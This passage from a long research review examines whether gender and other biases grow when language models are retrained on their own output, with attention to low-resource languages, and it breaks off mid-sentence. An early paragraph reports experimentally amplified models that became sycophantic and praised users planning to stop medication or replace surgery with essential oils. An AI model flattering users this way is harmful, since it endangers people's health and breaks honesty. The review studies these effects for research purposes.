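The writing of most of the amplified models also got worse. One lucky model answered almost entirely in emojis, a hopeless Llama model repeated "I'm sorry", and misaligned models wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues argue that this naturally limits amplification, since nobody would want to use or release such a model.

Loss of coherence did less to limit amplification in preference training, where GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the amplified models as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. It also did little to limit sycophancy in the supervised runs. Those models relied on stock phrases of praise but remained fluent, and they applauded users who planned to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

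It would probably be weaker still for a social stereotype. A model has to write strangely to score 100 for luckiness, but stories in which the nurse is a woman read normally, even when there are a thousand of them. Proskurina and colleagues had already found that a gender gap widened before exam accuracy fell.

### Gender bias under repeated prompting

None of the seven implanted traits is a social stereotype, but Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, studied gender bias in Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They started with 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", covering stereotypically female jobs, stereotypically male jobs and neutral topics. The model generated five texts from each instruction, then five more from each new text for two more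 rounds, producing 250, 1,250 and 6,250 texts. The team ran this process from three sets of starting instructions, with intended bias levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The experiment did not retrain Gemma. It trained only a small classifier to measure the results, so it is evidence about repeated prompting, not self-training.

They used two measures of bias in the text. The embedding measure turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with the averages for the male-associated and female-associated seeds. A text counts as biased if it is much closer to one average than to the other. The rule-based measure is the share of gendered texts that stereotypically pair a pronoun with a job, such as "she" with "nurse".

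| Intended starting bias | Measure | Seeds | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Embedding | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 | +36% |
| 0.3 | Embedding | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 | −26% |
| 0.6 | Embedding | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 | −26% |
| 0.1 | Rule-based | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 | +71% |
| 0.3 | Rule-based | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 | +24% |
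| 0.6 | Rule-based | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 | −1% |

On the embedding measure, bias rose in runs that started low and fell in runs that started high. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model's output returns to a bias level between 0.11 and 0.13 wherever it starts. As that would predict, the gap between the highest and lowest runs roughly halved, from 0.193 to 0.094. But the high-bias run ended at 0.203, well above that range, and three generations are too few to tell whether it would have reached it.

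The embedding measure can also count an instruction to describe a nurse's duties as biased simply because nursing is a stereotypically female job. If the later texts shifted from jobs to other subjects, the score would fall without the model becoming any fairer.

The results on the rule-based measure are less reassuring. Bias rose by 71% in the low-bias run and by 24% in the middle run, and it barely changed in the high-bias run. If Gemma tends toward a level of its own on this measure, that level is above 0.5, so a developer who carefully chose low-bias prompts would lose much of the benefit.

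Some return to a model's default behavior is also to be expected here, because the weights never changed and the original prompts had less influence with each generation. Self-training does change the weights, so the level of bias the model returns to could change too.

### Gender-swapped text

Kattamuri and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. In gender-swapped augmentation, they paired each gendered prompt with its opposite, such as "male nurse" with "female nurse". Because swapping adds text, they used a control in which they added neutral instructions until the dataset was equally large. In a second method, they filtered out texts with a rule-based score above 0.4.

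They trained a classifier to predict gender associations from the texts, and used the difference between its predicted probabilities for male and female as the bias score. Swapping cut this score from 0.424 to 0.005 for the low-bias seeds, from 0.140 to 0.009 for the middle ones and from 0.057 to 0.039 for the high-bias ones. The team reports a 91% reduction in the average score. Averaging the three separate reductions instead gives about 75%, because swapping lowered the score least where the intended bias was highest. Filtering lowered the score to 0.241 for the low-bias seeds, but nearly doubled it to 0.278 for the middle ones and made no difference for the high-bias ones. The neutral additions did not help on average.

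The classifier score may exaggerate the benefit of swapping. Without any treatment, the low-bias seeds had by far the worst score and the high-bias seeds the best, the reverse of the order on the other two measures, possibly because the score partly reflects unequal numbers of male and female examples. If so, swapping would lower the score by making those numbers equal, even if the stereotypes in the text stayed the same. The control, which adds neutral instructions, leaves the imbalance in place, so it can't show whether the score exaggerates the benefit.

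The measures also gave conflicting results for swapping. Swapped text had the highest embedding bias of all the methods but the lowest classifier score. Kattamuri and colleagues' explanation is that swapping creates two clearly separate but balanced groups of texts, one male and one female. That is plausible, but their statistical test found no significant difference in embedding bias between swapped and untreated text, so the conflict may not be real.

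### The level a model returns to

The idea of a level to which learners return comes from research on human language. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's speech. Every learner starts with the same prior, $P_0(h)$, which is how probable each hypothesis $h$ about the language seems before any evidence. After hearing data $d$, the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

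$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P_0(h).$$

The outcome depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if learners sample each hypothesis in proportion to its updated probability, the chain ends up reflecting the prior, whatever data it began with. If the prior gives 60% to one hypothesis and 40% to another, learners far down the chain will hold the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Bias therefore moves toward its level in the prior, whether it starts above or below it.

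If each learner instead adopts the single most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much data passes between generations. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* proves that in this case the chain eventually settles on one hypothesis at a peak of the prior. A small preference, such as 60–40, can become nearly 100–0. Filtering the data can change which hypothesis the chain settles on, but some preference in the prior still grows.

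The same theory can therefore support either growth or stability in bias, and language models don't fit either version exactly. The case for growth is stronger when developers favour the model's most likely outputs than when they sample its outputs without adjustment.

The theory assumes that every learner has the same prior, which in self-training means restarting from the same model each generation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, running two 7-billion-parameter models through ten generations with 50,000 generated passages each time. They measured linguistic structure, not social bias, but two of their findings are relevant.

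One study supports the idea of a common level, since two quite different starting texts led to similar final scores. The study measured how consistently English sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, with higher scores meaning more consistency. When the starting text was ordinary, the score peaked at 0.47 and ended at 0.31. When it was artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, the score started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33.

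Guo and colleagues also found that regular word forms increased at the expense of irregular ones in English, German and Turkish, even though the team restarted from the same base model every time. Restarting therefore doesn't always prevent a majority pattern from growing. Gender stereotypes might grow in the same way, since they also favour the common case over the rare one, but the team didn't test that.

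Even if a model has its own level of bias, training can shift it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed OLMo 3, a fully open family of models, through the stages after pretraining. At each stage, the model wrote stories about invented people given only their job and education, so it had to assume their gender. It became more likely to choose a woman with every stage. Except in heavily male jobs, its choices were skewed towards women compared with the US workforce. The fine-tuning text had a 7.7% surplus of female words, which is too small to explain the shift. A loop that restarts from the pretrained OLMo would therefore have a different level of bias to return to than one that restarts from the finished chatbot, and neither level would necessarily match reality.

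### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in almost every design choice that could affect the answer.

| Experiment | Trait | Text per round | Start of each round | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised and document fine-tuning | Implanted | Tens of texts to 1,000 | Mostly restarted | Held or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Implanted | Mostly 40–160 pairs of answers | Continued | Grew |
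| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Implanted | 40–600 pairs of answers | Restarted | Held or faded |
| Kattamuri and colleagues | Gender bias | 250–6,250 texts | No retraining | Low rose, high fell (embedding measure) |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Gender bias | 27,752 biographies | Both | Grew |

The origin of the trait probably matters most. The initial models in Roe and colleagues' experiments were not superstitious or hopeless, so every restart brought back a model without the trait, which had to learn it again from a limited sample of text. The trait would naturally fade under those conditions. A model that learned a gender stereotype in pretraining still has it after every restart, so even if everything else worked the same way, the stereotype would return to its original strength, not to zero. The finding that implanted traits fade is therefore poor evidence that stereotypes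 will fade too.

Roe and colleagues deliberately made amplification easy to find. According to their summary, they used extreme seed examples and only model-written text in later rounds because they had seen no amplification in more realistic set-ups. If amplification is rare even under these conditions, it should be rarer in ordinary training. This argument is good for personas but less convincing for stereotypes, which are already common in a model's writing and don't need extreme examples to persist.

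The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement. Roe and colleagues found that larger samples kept a trait steady, but Proskurina and colleagues used a far larger set of biographies and the gap still widened. How the teams updated the weights might be part of the reason. Proskurina and colleagues adjusted every weight, while Roe and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Nobody has repeated either experiment with the other method.

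Roe and colleagues' definition of amplification also makes growth look rarer in their results, because it requires a rise of at least 15 points. If a model made 80 of 100 doctors men and later made 90 of them men, the 10-point rise would not count. A trait that started above 85 could never qualify, because the scale stops at 100, and some of their runs deliberately began with traits above 80. The threshold suits a search for runaway personas, but it could miss a slow increase in an already strong stereotype every time.

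The GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues differs from the persona experiments in much the same ways. It tracked a slant that the model already had, used over a thousand articles and carried the weights forward from one round to the next. But continued training alone can't explain why the slant grew, since Roe and colleagues' document runs also used continued training and showed no amplification.

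### Growth after a restart

People who hold this view have the most trouble explaining why the gender gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured also widened in restarted training. They have a reasonable answer for the seeded version, where the early jump looks like a single shift to a higher level and the later movement looks like chance.

The few-shot version is harder to explain this way. The test used attorney and paralegal as each other's wrong answer, so the two gaps can be read together. The attorney gap grew from 20.50 before any synthetic text to 40.81 in the first round and 49.72 in the fifth. The paralegal gap widened from −21.21 to −23.53 and then −34.40. The model increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals and male paralegals for attorneys. Random noise is unlikely to push both gaps in the stereotypical direction. But the nurse gap barely changed overall, from −8.75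 to −10.39, so the growth was limited to some professions.

The two teams also measured different behaviour. Roe and colleagues scored what a model wrote, while Proskurina and colleagues tested how it classified biographies written by people. Both results could be right, because a model could keep writing the same share of fictional attorneys as women while relying more and more on gender to guess a real person's job. An audit that only counted women and men in the generated text would miss that growing bias.

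## The case that low-resource languages face the greater risk

Almost all the evidence on whether bias grows comes from English. The fullest argument that low-resource languages face a greater risk is in *Position*, a paper that Devon Jarvis and colleagues, mainly at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Jarvis and colleagues start from model collapse, which removes rare patterns first. In a multilingual model, a small language is itself a rare pattern. They expect bias to grow through the same process, as majority views replace the views that are lost. For example, if a community has recently replaced an insulting name for itself, most older text still uses the insult. A model will tend to use it too, and its output then adds to the text that contains it. They call this "value-lock", a term from a 2021 paper by Emily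 Bender and colleagues.

Training on generated text should do more damage when there is little human text to dilute it, when weaker models generate it, when few people or tools can catch its errors, and when nobody can afford to repeat a failed training run. Low-resource languages tend to have all four problems, but the evidence for each is uneven.

### Little human text to dilute the generated text

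A million generated pages make up about 1% of a collection that also holds 100 million human-written pages, but half of a collection that holds only a million human-written pages. Jarvis and colleagues expect the amount of generated text in a language to rise with the number of speakers, because generating text costs little everywhere, while the amount of human text online rises with wealth. Poorer communities would then have less generated text in total, but it would make up a larger share of the text in their languages. They concede that generated text might instead be distributed across languages in the same proportions as human text. Its share would then be similar in every language, and high-resource languages might even be harmed first.

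Evidence from machine translation fits the view that low-resource languages face the greater risk. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, took 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and grouped those that were translations of each other. The sentences came from web pages dated 2017 to 2020, before language-model chatbots were widely used. In the ten languages with the most text, a translated sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Translations of sentences that appeared in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than translations of sentences that appeared in only two. Thompson and colleagues infer that machines produced most of the translated text in lower-resource languages, and a large part of all the text in those languages.

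The inference is indirect because the study scored translation quality only between large languages such as English, German and Chinese, and had no figures for the total text in the 36 smallest languages. Languages that translation systems didn't support would also have escaped the problem.

The choice of what to translate also matters for bias. When linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of those that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. Many of these sentences came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners, probably published to earn advertising money. Translating such articles in bulk into a small language may also bring in their assumptions about men and women, even if the translation is perfect.

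*MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined about 144,000 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a web collection used to train multilingual models. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Excluding the Hebrew and the small unclassified remainder, at least two-fifths of the Yiddish was machine-translated.

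The problem has also grown quickly in the South Slavic languages, which have more text available. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, inspected the 250 websites that contributed the most text to several of their collections. They removed 1% of texts from the 2021–22 crawl and 15% from the 2024 crawl because the sites were mostly machine-written, machine-translated or badly garbled.

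Text from modern language models, however, is more common on English pages than on pages in other languages, according to the best current measurement. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to August 2026 and estimated how many contained text that a language model had written or edited. By the end of that period, the share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The difference had been less than one percentage point in early 2023.

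This doesn't settle the matter for small languages, because Visokay and colleagues pooled every language except English. Spanish and Japanese pages could easily hide a higher share of machine-written text in Hausa. To correct for their detector's mistakes, they assumed it caught 36% of machine-written texts in all those languages, the rate from a test. If it catches only about 20%, the non-English share would be about as high as the English one. They also treated anything the detector flagged before 2022 as a false alarm, so neither figure includes the older machine translations that Thompson and colleagues studied.

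Two other counts of AI-generated text don't cover low-resource languages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that about 35% of new websites had AI-written or AI-assisted text by mid-2025, but they sampled only English sites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, flagged over 5% of new English articles as AI-generated, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The first premise is therefore well supported for machine translation but not yet for chatbot text.

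### Weaker models writing the text

A model that performs poorly in a language should generate worse training text in it. In an extreme case, an Odia translator that Bathla and colleagues trained on its own output collapsed. Anikina and colleagues' classifier results allow a broader comparison.

In classifying requests to a voice assistant, a classifier trained on the best generated text scored lower than one trained on human text by 2.3 points in English, 9.3 in Swahili and 14.3 in Welsh, as the argument predicts. In sorting sentences by topic, however, the loss was about the same in all three languages, at 10.6 points in English, 10.3 in Swahili and 10.8 in Welsh, possibly because the human sentences in that test were themselves translations from English. Neither test measured bias, and a model can write clumsy Welsh without becoming more likely to portray nurses as women.

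Jarvis and colleagues also ran a small test, which they call preliminary. They measured how well GPT-2 predicted sentences in several languages, then added text that GPT-2 had generated in each language and measured again. The scores for low-resource languages moved furthest towards the others, which they interpret as a sign that collapse makes languages more alike. This is weak evidence. They don't mention retraining the model, and a model usually predicts its own writing well, so adding that writing would improve the average score in any language. The languages with the worst scores also had the most room to improve. The largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which have far more text than Odia or Hausa.

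### Too few people and tools to catch the errors

Developers could keep machine-written text out of training data if they could recognise it. In one test, the detector that Visokay and colleagues relied on caught 72% of machine-written English texts, twice its rate for non-English texts. A commercial detector caught 71% of the same non-English texts, but it charges by the word, and the team could afford it only for checks. More than half of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages that none of their test sets covered, so the tests don't show how well either detector works on those pages.

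Even identifying a text's language is hard. For *FineWeb2* (2025), a web collection covering about 1,900 languages, developers looked for words distinctive of each language. In roughly a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of these words. When a small language has a large relative, text in the larger language sometimes makes up over 90% of the data labeled as the smaller one. The developers filtered out much of this text, but a word list can't be used to detect whether a sentence is machine-written or insulting.

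That takes speakers of the language, and they are scarce. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another multilingual collection, native or fluent speakers checked samples in 23 languages, an average of 348 documents per language. They found that the Bosnian data was mostly Serbian. They also disagreed about what counts as bad text. One Czech reviewer marked 34% of documents as unnatural, and another marked only 1%. If a language had only one volunteer reviewer, no one would discover such a disagreement.

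Wikipedia shows what can happen when machine text is added faster than people can check it. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, reports volunteers' estimates that 40% to 60% of articles in four African-language editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. These are rough estimates, and the Inuktitut figure includes pages that people may have partly written.

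According to the same article, Kenneth Wehr began by deleting almost everything in the Greenlandic edition when he took over its management about four years earlier. Wikipedia's language committee later accepted a proposal to close the edition. The committee explained, in a statement reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed over two decades, although the language has about 60,000 speakers, and that translation tools had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

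Developers treat Wikipedia as high-quality text and, as Thompson and colleagues note, typically repeat it several times in the training data. A bad translation on Wikipedia can therefore influence the next model more than the same sentence on an advertising site. A model's errors could plausibly be passed on to later models this way, though nobody has traced a particular error through the full loop.

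### The cost of wasted training

Jarvis and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model from earlier work on collapse to estimate how much more training data is needed when some of it is synthetic. With human data alone, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 means increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000. If 10% of the data is synthetic, reaching 0.01 takes 100,000 examples. Over that range, the error falls in proportion to $1/n$ for human data, where $n$ is the number of examples, but only to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the mixture.

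Buying more human text to avoid this problem would be expensive. By one estimate, paying people for a model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. A rich company might be able to fund part of that, but a university team working on Chichewa probably could not.

The tenfold penalty is theoretical, and Jarvis and colleagues accept that it may be pessimistic. It depends on the quality of the synthetic data, and the same theory predicts that the damage becomes more visible as datasets grow, which would affect English first. Small models are also cheap to retrain, and Devine and colleagues spent under $50 on each of theirs. The penalty is only indirectly linked to bias. A team that can afford only one large training run can't easily start again when it discovers a stereotype, but the calculation covers error in general and doesn't show which errors remain.

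### The reply from people who build synthetic corpora

Developers who generate text for these languages answer that many would otherwise have no usable model. Their strongest evidence is improvement on practical tasks, including the translation gains that Devine and colleagues reported. Results from Anikina and colleagues show how much a few human examples can help. They trained a classifier to tell positive Slovenian texts from negative ones. When a model generated the training texts from a description of each category, the classifier scored 50.2, about what guessing would give. When the model was also given ten real Slovenian examples per category and filtered its own output, the score rose to 76.4. A hundred real examples per category gave 83.4.

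That is a large gain for a team that can find only twenty labelled sentences. But it isn't dependable, because the same method scored 37.2 in Welsh, slightly below the 40.3 from descriptions alone. There is also no comparison with a classifier trained on just the twenty real examples.

Reported gains from translated training text could also be inflated, because the text might contain test questions in another language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion-token collection of machine translations in 36 languages. Before translating, its developers searched the English originals for overlap with common tests. They removed about 35,000 documents per language, or 0.0002%, and found that this made no measurable difference to a trained model. Leaked test questions are therefore unlikely to explain gains from that collection, though other developers may have been less careful.

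Developers can sometimes train on human writing instead of synthetic text. Katz and colleagues built a Yiddish model by further training an open model from Meta on about 915 million words of human writing, mostly from scanned books. Training took 207 hours on one processor, and the model outperformed other open models of similar size on the team's Yiddish tests. But Yiddish has an unusually rich printed literature for a language with so little text online. Languages that are mainly spoken lack a comparable supply of books to scan, and old books contain stereotypes of their own.

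The two sides disagree less than the title of the ICML paper suggests. Jarvis and colleagues think that adding synthetic text in a small language is probably better than letting the language become even rarer in the training data, but they object that communities then have to contaminate their own data to keep their language represented. The danger is in later models trained on the first model's output. Builders can point to benefits in the first model, but benchmark gains from a single round are no evidence about the later ones.

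### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured a social bias over several rounds of self-training in a low-resource language. Bathla and colleagues measured translation quality in Odia and Swahili, and Yang and colleagues measured how often the model's answers won comparisons in Bengali and Swahili. Proskurina and colleagues measured gender bias, but only in English. Jarvis and colleagues cite the GPT-2 experiment on US news to link collapse to bias, and they complain that most research on collapse uses theoretical models, controlled datasets or high-resource settings. *Losing our Tail, Again*, a position paper that makes a similar case about translation and the loss of rare grammatical forms, also draws on existing research rather than a new loop experiment.

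The argument therefore extends English results to other languages. No one has tested whether a higher share of generated text makes a stereotype grow faster in a low-resource language, whether weaker models strengthen stereotypes more than strong ones do, or whether the errors reviewers miss become more common in the next model. The extra harm from training on contaminated data is also untested in these languages.

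Findings from English may not hold for low-resource languages. Training on generated text can strengthen the link between "she" and "nurse" in English, but Bengali has no gendered pronouns, so the stereotype would have to spread through names, descriptions or translations. A weak model might also break down before its bias grows, which may have happened even in English with the attorneys in the biography experiment. Jarvis and colleagues raise the possibility that false beliefs could fade over many rounds, because there are many ways to be wrong and no single error should dominate. This is least likely for stereotypes, since a widely shared stereotype already dominates other errors.

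## What makes a skew grow: sampling, selection and the supply of human text

Nobody has tested how a social bias changes when a model for a low-resource language is trained repeatedly on its own text, so predictions have to be based on how skews grow in general. How much a skew grows depends heavily on how developers sample text from the model, which outputs they keep and how much new human writing they add.

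### A toy example

Suppose a model writes stories about engineers, and 70% of the engineers are men. In each round, it writes 1,000 new stories, and developers retrain it until it exactly reproduces the proportions in those stories. Let $p_t$ be the share of the model's engineers who are men after round $t$.

With plain sampling, at a temperature of 1, the software picks "he" or "she" exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply. The expected share then never changes, and only chance moves it. The standard deviation of that chance movement, with $n$ stories in a round, is

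$$\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{n}},$$

or about 1.4 percentage points here. These small errors add up, because each round copies the last one and nothing pulls the share back to 70%. Eventually one gender disappears from the stories altogether, but that takes over 1,200 rounds on average, and in 30% of such loops the men are the ones to disappear. With only 30 stories per round, the standard deviation is 8.4 points, which may help explain the erratic results Roe and colleagues got from their smallest samples.

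A lower temperature changes the expected share itself. At temperature $T$, the software divides the log-odds by $T$:

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, the share of engineers who are men goes from 70% to 77% in one round and to 99% in five. This doesn't require anyone to prefer male engineers, because the setting makes whatever is already more common even more common. It would push the share of men among nurses from 30% towards 0% just as fast.

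Now suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of each round's data is new human text in which 70% of engineers are men. If $f(p)$ is the share after the temperature has done its work, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.7\,\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,f(p_t).$$

With half human text, the share settles near 78%. With a fifth, it settles near 91%.

| Share of engineers who are men (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
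|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (expected share) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 70 | 77 | 85 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Temperature 0.7, one-fifth human text | 70 | 76 | 81 | 85 | 88 | 89 | 91 |
| Temperature 0.7, half human text | 70 | 74 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 78 | 78 |

These figures show the shares the model has learned, which an auditor would find by sampling at temperature 1. Users who get stories sampled at 0.7 see a stronger skew. In the last row, the model that has settled at 78% writes about 86% of its engineers as men at that lower temperature.

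The toy model leaves out a lot. Real training doesn't reproduce proportions exactly, and its errors may lean one way. Temperature acts on every token, not on one choice per story, so a stereotype that shows up in names, hobbies and adjectives could sharpen faster or slower than the pronouns do. In restarted training, the early model's habits come back each round. The toy model also tracks only what a language model writes, whereas Proskurina and colleagues measured how a model classifies real people. It is mainly useful for separating slow random drift, which can go either way, from fast sharpening, which always favours the majority.

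### Calibration and stability

This reasoning goes back to *Data Feedback Loops*. In its main example, a model tags web photos of female healthcare workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which is which. A model that always picks the most likely tag labels everyone a nurse. If its tags then make up half of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that tags a random two-thirds as nurses leaves the share at 67%. But developers have a reason to prefer the first model, because it gets 67% of the tags right and the second gets only about 56%.

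Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's output stays within some small amount $\delta$ of the bias in its training data, whatever that bias is. (The 2023 version of the paper renames this "uniform faithfulness".) Suppose people add $m$ new examples in every round and the model adds $k$. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias can then never move further from the human level than

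$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

To derive the bound, suppose the dataset has settled at a level $B$ above the human one. The model's output is then at most $B+\delta$ above the human level. Mixing that output with the human examples has to give $B$ again, so the largest possible $B$ satisfies $B = \frac{k}{m+k}(B+\delta)$. Solving this gives $B = \frac{k}{m}\delta$, and adding the model's own $\delta$ gives the bound. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.7 adds at most 7.9 points per round. With half human text, the bound is twice that, or 15.8 points, which matches the rise from 70% to the about 86% that users see.

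The bound holds for any number of rounds, so a loop can stay stable indefinitely. But the result is less reassuring when $\delta$ is larger, and $\delta$ varies widely across the team's experiments.

In the most stable case, half the pictures in a set of animals and vehicles were dogs. After 90 rounds in which an image classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy improved because it had more data. The skew grew this little even though the classifier always gave its best guess, which might be expected to sharpen it. Taori and Hashimoto point to earlier evidence that classifiers trained until they fit their data perfectly tend to make mistakes in the same proportions as the data, so they behave much like samplers.

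Gender labels were far less stable. The team used imSitu, a collection of photos labelled with the activity and the people doing it, and picked out activities, such as cooking, in which 60% to 80% of the people shown were women. Overall, 70% of the people in these photos were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities in which only 20% to 40% of the people shown were women, the share labelled as women fell below 10%. The loop therefore strengthened male and female stereotypes at the same time, as sharpening would.

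In the female-skewed activities, 20 of the 27 points appeared before the loop began, when the team trained the first model on human labels alone. With an error that large, the bound allows more than 100% women even when people supply half the labels, so it places no limit on the bias. Extra human labels also made very little difference. Human data works well against small errors that build up over many rounds, but poorly against a model that exaggerates heavily every time.

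### Sampling against beam search in GPT-2

The third experiment is the closest to self-training on text. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences when given the first half, using a collection of sentences that varied in toxicity (insulting or otherwise abusive language). They began with 20,000 human examples and added 5,000 each round, 4,000 of them written by the model. Each round, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on the enlarged dataset.

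The study compared two ways of generating text, nucleus sampling and beam search. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, here those that together make up 90% of the probability. Beam search keeps the ten most likely partial sentences at each step and returns the most likely complete one, so it is much closer than nucleus sampling to always giving the model's best guess.

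Toxicity didn't grow with either nucleus sampling or beam search. The first models wrote toxic text 14.5% of the time, compared with 23% in the human data. After 13 rounds, the rate was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling and had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. The paper's introduction lists toxicity among the things that amplify, which is true only in the sense that beam search widened the gap between the model's rate and the higher human rate.

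The fall makes sense if toxic completions are usually the less likely ones, since sharpening removes minority patterns whether they are good or bad. But beam search may not protect a small language from offensive terms. If most of the older text about a people uses an insulting name for them, as in the example from Jarvis and colleagues, the insult is the majority pattern and the respectful name would disappear.

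The contrast was clearer for repetition, which the team measured by counting quotation marks because GPT-2's repetitive completions were full of them. Human text had about 0.1 quotation marks per completion. With nucleus sampling the count rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and with beam search from 2.5 to 5.7, which is higher than the theory predicted. The theory's guarantee doesn't apply to beam search, whose output need not match the training data.

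Training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples, cut the final count under beam search to 0.8. But a quarter of the five-token sequences in the output of the first model trained this way were copied directly from the training text, up from 11%, and its writing was less coherent. Wang, Wu and colleagues later borrowed this idea for their political-slant experiment, with the disappointing results described earlier.

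The 2023 version acknowledges that its set-up assumes human writing doesn't change, only one model adds text to the web, and everything this model writes goes back into the data. In practice, people post the outputs they like.

### What fresh human text can do

Early evidence on adding human text was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained language models on generated logic expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the loss of variety without stopping it.

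A more recent theoretical result is more hopeful. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied a very simple language model that estimates the probability of each next word by counting. Let $R_t$ be its expected squared error after round $t$, measured against the true human probabilities. If round $t$ uses $n_t$ examples, and each has a probability $\alpha_t$ of being new human text, then

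$$R_t = \frac{n_0}{n_t}R_0 + \frac{n_t-1}{n_t}(1-\alpha_t)^2 R_{t-1}.$$

The first term is the chance error from drawing a new sample. The second is the error carried over from the previous model, which human text shrinks quickly because $(1-\alpha_t)$ is squared. Each round keeps 25% of the old error when half the text is human, and 81% when a tenth is.

If the samples are large but stay the same size, the error levels off at about 1.3 times its starting value when half the text is human-written, and at about 5.3 times when a tenth is. In the toy example at temperature 1, half human text would limit chance variation to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points indefinitely, whereas without human text one gender would eventually disappear.

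If the samples keep growing and the share of human text doesn't fall towards zero, the error vanishes in the long run, even if nobody separates the human text from the synthetic. The error also vanishes if the share falls towards zero slowly enough, for example in proportion to $1/t$ while the dataset grows in proportion to $t^2$.

But the human text has to be new. Bakshi and Chakraborty also proved that if later rounds add no information about human writing, a developer could always have done at least as well with the original data. Keeping the original text and adding each synthetic batch to it prevents collapse. For batches of equal size, the error stays below about 2.6 times its starting value, but it never ends up lower than it started.

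One paper tested four versions of the loop with a small GPT-2 model and the plots of about 34,000 films. When the model trained only on synthetic plots, its predictions of real ones became extremely poor. It stayed roughly stable when old data accumulated, or when a fixed number of new human plots was added to a growing number of synthetic ones. It improved in only one version, apparently the one with a constant share of new human plots. The paper mislabels the run that improved, and it gives the human share as 25% but describes a mix in which three-quarters of the plots are human.

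The result is weaker for stereotypes than it sounds, because the proof assumes plain sampling. In the toy example, when the temperature is 0.7 and half the text is human, the share of male engineers settles at 78% however many stories the model writes. More data removes chance errors but not the systematic shift caused by the lower temperature. Even when the proof's assumptions hold, the model only recovers the human distribution, in which 70% of the engineers are men.

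Adding new human-written text in every round is also difficult for low-resource languages, which have little of it. A team working on Chichewa could help prevent collapse by reusing its 688 human-written examples in every round, but it would have to find new writing each time for the model to improve.

### Filters, judges and rewards

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They discard drafts that look bad, or have a judge choose the best of several. This selection can increase a skew even when the model samples at temperature 1.

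Suppose the toy model writes its stories in pairs, and a judge picks one of each pair for training. When one engineer is a man and the other a woman, the judge chooses the man's story 55% of the time, perhaps because it reads as slightly more natural. The share of men then follows

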